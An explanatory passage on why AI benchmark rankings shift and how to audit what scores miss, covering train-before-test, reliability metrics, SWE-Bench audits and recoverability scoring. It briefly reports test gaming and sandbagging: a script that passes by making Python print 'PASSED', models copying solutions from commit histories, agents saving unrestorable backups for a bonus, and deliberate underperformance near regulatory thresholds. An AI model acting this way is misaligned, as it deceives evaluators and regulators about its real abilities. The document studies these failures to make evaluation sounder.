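Before S is added, P and Q tie with 10 wins each. Q beats S on all nine tasks and P beats S on only six, giving Q 19 wins and P 16. (P has 17 in the paper, which doesn't change the order.) Q moves into first place even though neither P nor Q has changed and their order on every task is the same.

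This also happens on real benchmarks. Zhang and Hardt changed the order of the top fifth of models on HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, by adding weaker models. On benchmarks that average scores, adding random errors to one task's labels shrinks the gaps between models on that task, so that task counts for less in the average. Across 18 benchmarks, rankings were easier to disturb in these ways when the best model varied more from task to task. The researchers looked for the largest disruption they could find, so their results show what is possible rather than how much a leaderboard usually moves.

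Hardt adds that new models are becoming too good for people to grade. AI judges can help, but they tend to favour models similar to themselves. According to his group's theory, when the judge is no better than the model it grades, adding its opinions with statistical correction helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Hardt's remedy for unequal practice is to give every model the same practice before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They trained each model on each benchmark's training questions, then scored it on the test questions. They used three training settings for every pairing of model and benchmark, which took more than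 4,000 training runs.

They measured how well two benchmarks agreed using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that as many pairs disagree as agree. Without the extra training, τ averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs in the same order. With it, τ averaged 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairings of benchmarks. For the two maths tests, τ rose from a modest 0.55 to 0.84.

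The extra training might have created this agreement instead of uncovering it. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models, before that training, predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of them could have seen. For models that had only been pretrained, the ranking by prediction matched the later benchmark rankings well, with an average τ of 0.78, so the agreement seems to reflect something the models already had. For models that had also been trained to follow instructions, the average τ was only 0.51.

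The method measures how good a model could become at a task after training for it, which is useful to a company choosing a model to adapt. A customer who will use the model without further training needs the ordinary score, because better preparation is a real advantage in use. The method also requires training data, which many newer benchmarks don't provide, and permission to train the model, which some companies don't easily give. The study's largest models had 14 billion parameters, so it hasn't shown that rankings of the strongest commercial systems would stabilize in the same way. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for a training set by using reinforcement learning at test time, and this brought the rankings on two maths benchmarks into similar agreement.

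### Whether other qualities rise with the score

A ranking can be perfectly stable and still measure the wrong thing. The case for keeping headline scores is much stronger if the qualities they omit tend to improve along with them. Those qualities could also stay the same or get worse, so whether they improve must be tested.

One reason for optimism is that scores on different benchmarks tend to move together. Zhang and colleagues put their results in a table of models and benchmarks and calculated the first principal component, the single number per model that best reproduces the differences in the table. This number rose with the amount of computing used in pretraining. It accounted for 70% of the variance in ordinary scores and 86% after equal training, with 93% for the latter within one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen. So a model that does well on one of these tests will probably do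 well on the others.

The factor is large partly because the models varied so much in size. The smallest had 70 million parameters and the largest 200 times as many, so general ability was bound to explain much of the difference in their scores. It might explain less of the difference between two leading models. More importantly, the study used only benchmarks that produce a score, and most of the 24 are multiple-choice tests of accuracy. We can infer little from their common factor about whether a model keeps a backup or records its sources, since none of the tests measured either.

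Rabanser and colleagues measured qualities that accuracy leaves out. They tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web. The second was τ-bench, from which they used 26 airline tasks that earlier reviewers had confirmed to be error-free. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

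Their twelve metrics fall under four headings:

| Quality | What it covers | Change in newer models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Same result, similar steps and similar cost each time | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Similar accuracy after rewording, format changes or tool failures | Already high for failures and formats, modest gains for rewording |
| Predictability | Stated confidence that matches results | Confidence better matched to average accuracy, but uneven at separating right answers from wrong ones |
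| Safety | Few violations of rules, and mild ones | Clearly fewer violations |

An overall score combining the first three improved only slightly over 24 months, even though accuracy rose substantially. The score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety separate because an average can hide a rare disaster.

The measure of whether an agent gets the same result each time shows how reliability can lag behind accuracy. For a task that the agent solves in a share p of its attempts, it is:

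consistency = (2p − 1)²

Like pass^k, consistency distinguishes between agents with the same accuracy. An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task has a consistency of 0.36, while one that always solves the same 80% of tasks has a consistency of 1. A customer can learn which tasks to give the second agent, but the first might fail at any of them.

The formula also gives an agent that always fails a consistency of 1, and that score falls to 0 if the agent improves until it solves each task in half of its attempts. So some of the missing progress may reflect models that have begun to solve tasks they used to fail every time. This could also help explain why small models were often as consistent as large ones, although Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem.

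The study is also limited because it used one harness per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge safety violations. It covered only two benchmarks, so it can't establish how widely reliability lags behind accuracy. It does show that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee improvement in everything else, although rule-breaking fell as models became more capable. Rabanser and colleagues think developers probably trained deliberately for safety and calibrated confidence. If so, these qualities improved because someone was measuring them, not as a by-product of higher accuracy.

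*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, cites a 2024 study which found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capability. More capable models may be safer, or the tests may be measuring capability instead of safety. A developer could then present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which critics call "safetywashing".

The three neglected properties are mostly missing from this evidence too. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents made unauthorised changes, which overlaps with testing reversibility, but they didn't test whether anyone could undo those changes. They also didn't test whether an agent could trace a claim to its source or keep its work consistent between sessions.

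### The case for giving benchmarks a smaller role

Some critics see the competition itself as the problem, so they don't think better rankings would solve it. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They argue that benchmarks shape AI as well as measure it, and that commercial rivalry often puts record scores ahead of wider social concerns. They also describe earlier proposals to build evaluations around particular applications, with more attention to safety and fairness.

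Benchmark scores matter more when governments use them. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models are classified as a systemic risk and must meet additional obligations. A developer might then want a low score, and Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that people can deliberately make models underperform.

Their review is a good guide to what can go wrong, but it can't show how often it does. They included only work whose main purpose was to criticise benchmarks, so studies that found a benchmark working well were unlikely to appear.

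The ImageNot experiment answers part of the charge that competition narrows research. If ImageNet's peculiarities had steered the field towards designs that suited only ImageNet, the nine designs tested should have finished in a different order on such different images, but their order held. However, all nine had already succeeded in a field organised around ImageNet scores. We can't tell from the experiment which methods researchers would have invented if they hadn't been competing for accuracy, and critics such as Lotfi and colleagues worry most about the loss of those methods.

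Researchers could keep using benchmark accuracy to compare models without making it the only basis for deciding which ones to put to work. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real use, and higher levels when nobody will check its work. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to a programmer, who can reject its mistakes, but a poor choice for issuing refunds unattended. These minimum levels would also become targets, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise their reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures.

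## How to audit what a benchmark misses

Before anyone adds a minimum level of consistency or recoverability to a benchmark, they need to know what its score already measures and how accurately. An auditor can check the tasks one by one, compare the score with the claims people base on it, list the properties that can change the score, and test that list by experiment. Researchers have plenty of experience checking tasks, but the experiment is closer to a proposal than an established practice.

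### Check the items

A task is faulty if a correct solution can fail it or a wrong one can pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one implementation. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

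About 82 tasks are faulty, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were invalid. OpenAI's figure could still be too low, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. An audit that starts from failed attempts is also unlikely to find tests that let bad patches through.

Faulty tasks can also reveal leaks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an edit_only parameter that the description didn't explicitly request. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

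OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these with access to the code, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks to be broken. Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with only 4.1% in the agents' review. This kind of fault inflates scores, so an audit by agents alone could leave a benchmark looking harder than it is.

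Other audits of the same benchmark produced different totals. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Scale AI, the company behind the original, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. That is about twice OpenAI's total, but it includes 223 tasks for which they changed only the grading files, for instance to stop a script from running a whole project's tests. Without these, the total is 257, or 35%.

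In their audit, twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags on 200 tasks, about two hours per task, and rejected the flags on 45 of them. When they corrected a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve it from the new text.

The engineers discarded 33 tasks whose tests covered too little, rather than write new tests. The repaired benchmark therefore measures much the same thing as before, only more accurately. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the benchmark's 642 tasks, but a maintainer might still refuse to merge many of the model's patches.

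Auditors also have to check the scorer. SWE-Bench Pro's original harness ran its tests in the same sandbox the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could score 1 without changing the source code, by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". The new version applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project and tests it there. A team at the University of California, Berkeley found that a program could satisfy the scorers of eight agent benchmarks without doing the tasks.

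Few benchmarks will get 404 hours of expert attention, so researchers have tried to automate auditing. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13% for maths and 42% for safety, where the grading is more complicated.

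These flags are only suspected faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed 21 faults, and the automatic audit found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. Only 58% of its findings on those tasks closely matched a known fault, though some of the rest may have been real faults that the maintainers missed. Because the audit raises false alarms and misses real faults, the true share could be above or below 25.7%. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which presents a similar tool, treats a missed fault as worse than a false alarm, because a person can dismiss a false alarm by checking the cited evidence.

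When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, the ranking of models changed and average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The rise by itself is weak evidence that the tasks were faulty, because removing tasks that were hard but valid would also raise the average. The change in ranking matters more to someone choosing between models, because a broken task that some models pass by luck or memorization can put the wrong model first, while one that every model fails lowers all their scores equally.

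### Check the claim

People can claim more from a benchmark than it supports, even when its tasks are faultless. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at major conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately. Most of the papers also predate today's agent benchmarks.

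Bean and colleagues recommend, among other things, that designers acknowledge which aspects of a quality their benchmark leaves out. The designers of the customer records benchmark would only need to add one sentence, "The score does not reflect whether anyone can undo a merge." This would warn buyers not to assume that a high-scoring agent keeps backups.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Its two main conditions are that an agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and that a passing result should mean the agent completed the task. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had problems with the first condition, seven with the second, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

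In their τ-bench example, some airline customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to leave the database unchanged, so an agent that returns nothing passes. Such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Any evaluator can run a do-nothing agent before trusting a leaderboard, and doing so takes almost no effort.

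One checklist item that applies directly to unwanted changes recommends that scorers check irrelevant parts of the final state as well as relevant ones. In the customer records example, the scorer would query the whole table instead of just the active list.

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, approach the problem from the user's side. Their method, BenchRisk, estimates how well a benchmark protects people who rely on it from reaching a wrong conclusion. It lists 57 ways for that to happen and 196 remedies. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and an initial likelihood of 1, and a benchmark earns points by reducing either:

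points = severity before × likelihood before − severity after × likelihood after

For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access lowers the likelihood from 1 to 0.3, which earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56 points.

McGregor and colleagues used BenchRisk to score 26 benchmarks and found significant risks in all of them. Most did worst on longevity, which is how well a score keeps its value as developers become familiar with the test. On a 0 to 100 scale, GPQA scored 5 for longevity and MMLU scored 11. AILuminate, a safety benchmark that keeps its grader private, scored highest at 75. The ranking calls for some caution because AILuminate and BenchRisk share an author and the risk severities are expert estimates. What happened to SWE-bench Verified makes the low scores for public benchmarks easier to believe.

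All three reviews depend on people's judgments of documentation. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the scores themselves, comparing how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. If a benchmark measures bias, it should rank models in roughly the same order as other bias benchmarks. But the accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model, so the published figure may mostly show how well the model reasons.

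Weak agreement between two bias benchmarks doesn't prove that either is invalid, because they can define bias differently and both be reasonable. Desai and colleagues left out multi-turn tasks, so their results don't cover tests of agents.

### Map which properties can change the score

A benchmark could pass all of these checks and still leave out a property that a particular buyer needs. A coverage map starts from those needs, with a row for each benchmark, a column for each property the buyer cares about, and cells that record whether the property can change the score. The map below covers seven benchmarks that OpenAI and Anthropic cited when they announced GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and OpenAI also cites ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The AI software company Vellum lists Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE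 v1.1 and BrowseComp from the same announcement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* mentions Frontier-Bench and an internal test of organic chemistry. Both companies have since released newer models, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* now recommends GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

| Benchmark | What determines the score | Reversibility | Provenance | Long-term coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
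| ARC-AGI-3 | Levels solved and actions used | Indirectly, if a bad move costs extra actions | No | Indirectly, within a game |
| BrowseComp | The final answer | No | No | Indirectly, within a search |
| OSWorld 2.0 | The state of the computer afterwards | Only if a check covers it | Only if a check covers it | Indirectly, within a task |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE v1.1, Frontier-Bench | Tests on the finished work | Only if a test covers it | Only if a test covers it | Indirectly, within a task |
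| Anthropic's chemistry test | The inferred structure | No | No | No |

The entries are based on the usual scorer for each kind of test, and individual tasks may be exceptions. The companies also cited other benchmarks, so the table can't show what share of all launch results have these gaps.

The scores measure coherence best, because an agent that loses track of its plan will probably fail a long task. But none of them measures consistency between separate jobs. The cells marked "only if" take the most work to audit, because an auditor would have to open the tests and count how many check for a backup, a record of sources or anything similar.

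A "no" isn't always a problem. Nobody needs sources for a move in a puzzle game, but a law firm that chooses a research assistant by its BrowseComp score probably needs them for the assistant's answers.

Companies sometimes describe qualities without scoring them. Anthropic writes that Opus 5 is much better at verifying its work and that its own evaluations and early testing produced many examples, but readers can't work out a success rate from examples alone.

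Some outside tests measure properties that the usual scorers miss. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* describes a coding benchmark that counts unrequested edits as errors. In one task, at its lowest effort setting, Opus 5 fixed the problem by changing one character. At a much higher setting, it also rewrote 34 lines of surrounding code. A test suite that checked only the fix would have given both versions full marks.

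### Change one thing and score it again

Those two solutions come close to an experiment, since the task and the model were the same and they differed mainly in the amount of extra editing. An auditor can create such pairs deliberately by taking a finished run, changing only one property and scoring it again.

Here is what would happen with run B from the customer records example, which took 90 seconds:

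| Change to the finished run | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.91 |
| Delete the exported copy of the table | 0.91 |
| Delete the log | 0.91 |
| Delete the marked duplicates | 0.91 |
| Put a wrong phone number in the active list | −0.09 |

The middle three rows confirm that the benchmark does not score these properties. The wrong phone number is a control. If the score had stayed at 0.91 there too, the scorer might have been broken.

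Dan and colleagues did a basic version of this on SWE-Bench Pro V2 by confirming that the reference patch passes every task and an empty patch fails every task. An auditor could add a third patch that fixes the bug in the same way but removes every comment or copies the same code into five places. If it passes, the tests don't measure that aspect of quality.

The method can also test a newly added check. If the scorer now looks for an exported file, the auditor can replace the export with an empty file of the same name. If the score doesn't fall, the scorer is rewarding the file's existence rather than the ability to restore anything from it.

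Model judges make the comparison harder because they may grade the same work differently each time. If a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, even 25 readings of each version leave a margin of error of about 0.06 on the difference, which is larger than the 0.05 gap between runs A and B.

Editing a finished run shows only direct effects. To find out whether a backup also raises the pass rate, the evaluator still has to run the agent with and without it.

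### Three ways to add a missing property

Once an audit has found a property the benchmark misses, the designer can add a term for it to the score, make it a condition for scoring, or report it separately. Suppose a third agent's run, C, is as careful as run B but takes 240 seconds because the agent also tests that the backup works. Under the original rule, run C scores 1 − 0.24 = 0.76.

| Rule | Run A (40 s, can't be undone) | Run B (90 s, can be undone) | Run C (240 s, can be undone) |
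| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original score | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Bonus of 0.03 for recoverability | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Bonus of 0.10 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.86 |
| Gate | 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Paired metric | 0.96, no | 0.91, yes | 0.76, yes |

With a weighted sum, run B overtakes run A only if the bonus for recoverability exceeds 0.05, and run C does so only if it exceeds 0.20. The bonus has to exceed 0.001 for every extra second, so the designer who sets it is deciding how much extra time safety is worth. A bonus of 0.10 offsets up to 100 seconds of precautions, and an agent that needs longer scores higher by skipping them.

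The bonus should also depend on finishing the job. Otherwise an agent could export the table in 20 seconds, stop, and score 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, more than it would get for an honest failed attempt without a backup.

A gate removes the trade-off. If a run must be recoverable before anything else counts, run A gets 0 even if it finishes in one second. A gate suits mistakes that nobody would accept for the sake of speed, such as losing the only copy of a customer database. But it gives no credit for partial success. If an agent never keeps a backup, every attempt gets 0, and the agent has nothing to learn from during reinforcement learning. A gate would also be wrong for a customer who had asked for permanent erasure.

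A paired metric leaves the reader to decide how to weigh two measures. *Measuring What Really Matters*, a blog post by philheller, says that Andy Grove of Intel insisted on pairing measures of quantity with measures of quality so that people couldn't meet the first target at the expense of the second. It also claims that the AI industry relies almost entirely on unpaired metrics. This is an exaggeration, since OpenAI published a pair with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. But benchmarks already often score both accuracy and speed.

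Astra was better on both measures, so in this case the reader has no trade-off to weigh. Runs A and B are harder to rank. A company testing on dummy data might prefer A, and a bank would probably prefer B. A weighted sum would give both the same ranking.

The pair's weakness is that people usually turn it back into one number, because a leaderboard needs a ranking and a training algorithm needs a single reward. If readers look only at the first figure, developers have no more reason than before to improve the second. A pair is therefore better for published results, but training probably requires a gate or a bonus.

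### What the additions cost

The new measure becomes a target too. An agent that gets a bonus for making a backup may learn to save a file that nobody can restore. The scorer can prevent this by restoring the backup and comparing the result with the original, but that takes longer than checking for a file name, and somebody has to maintain the extra code.

Pass/fail requirements encourage people to do the least that passes. BenchRisk has this problem with benchmark designers, because McGregor and colleagues want designers to score their own work in future without having to provide evidence that they have adopted a remedy. They argue that designers know details that outsiders can't see. That may be true, but a designer who wants a good score can also claim credit for a procedure that nobody follows.

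Adding measures makes it easier to pick a flattering one. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good one on ten independent measures. The probability that the developer's model wins on at least one by chance is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. If the benchmark's operator names the headline pair of measures in advance and publishes every result, the developer can still advertise a single win, but readers can see the other nine results.

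One better score can't realistically replace all these measures. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) sorts 56 sources into 16 directions for measuring AI progress, including reliability, safety and results in the field, and concludes that none could replace all the others.

Every revision also makes old scores harder to compare with new ones. Costa found seven models that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its time horizon. The new version seemed to stretch the differences between models by about 20% on a logarithmic scale, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Detecting a 10% distortion would take roughly 31 models tested on both versions. A designer who adds a recoverability term should therefore keep publishing the old score for a while, so that readers can tell whether a lower score reflects a worse model or a stricter rule.

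### A measure that nobody trains on

Keeping an audit measure out of both training and selection is one way to slow these problems. Choosing a version by its recoverability score would tend to inflate that score, as with Chatbot Arena ratings, even if the measure was kept out of training.

If recoverability matters, developers should also train for it, because a measure that never influences development can't improve the agent. They could reward the agent for leaving a tested backup in training, then audit it with different tasks and a different method, such as asking a clerk to reverse five randomly chosen merges. If the training score rises and the clerk does no better, the agent has probably learned to score higher without making its work easier to undo.

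Some evidence suggests that private benchmarks stay useful longer. McGregor and colleagues compared how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks. Scores on the private version of ARC-AGI rose comparatively little between 2019 and mid-2024, while scores on the other six rose faster. They consider seven benchmarks far too few to support a conclusion, and ARC-AGI's puzzles may have been harder.

Secrecy also makes the items difficult to check. OpenAI and other auditors found the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because they could read the descriptions, tests and solutions. If the tasks had been private, models would have had fewer chances to memorise them, but the faults might have taken longer to find. A benchmark's operator could give independent auditors access under a confidentiality agreement and publish each set of tasks when retiring it.

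It is hard to enforce any of this from outside. A developer can keep the audit team separate from the training team, but customers cannot confirm it. OpenAI suggests that benchmark makers protect their files with passwords. It also suggests that developers filter out any file containing a canary string, a unique marker that identifies test data, but this filtering is voluntary.

Outsiders can sometimes detect a breach. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about SWE-bench Verified, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. This method can reveal memorised tasks, but it wouldn't expose a developer who trained on fresh tasks of the same type or used the scores to choose between versions.

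Benchmark operators have more power because they control access and can, for example, refuse to score unreleased versions. But to test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the operator has to send the tasks there, so it needs a promise that the developer won't keep them. Organisations that publish rankings can stop using a compromised test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI's audit because some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories.

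A buyer can also keep a private test. The company with the duplicate records could give an agent 50 merging jobs on invented customers, ask a clerk to reverse some of the merges in each using the agent's log, and never publish the jobs. If the clerk succeeded in 45, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. That is too imprecise to separate two similar agents, but it would easily distinguish an agent that usually keeps a usable log from one that usually doesn't.
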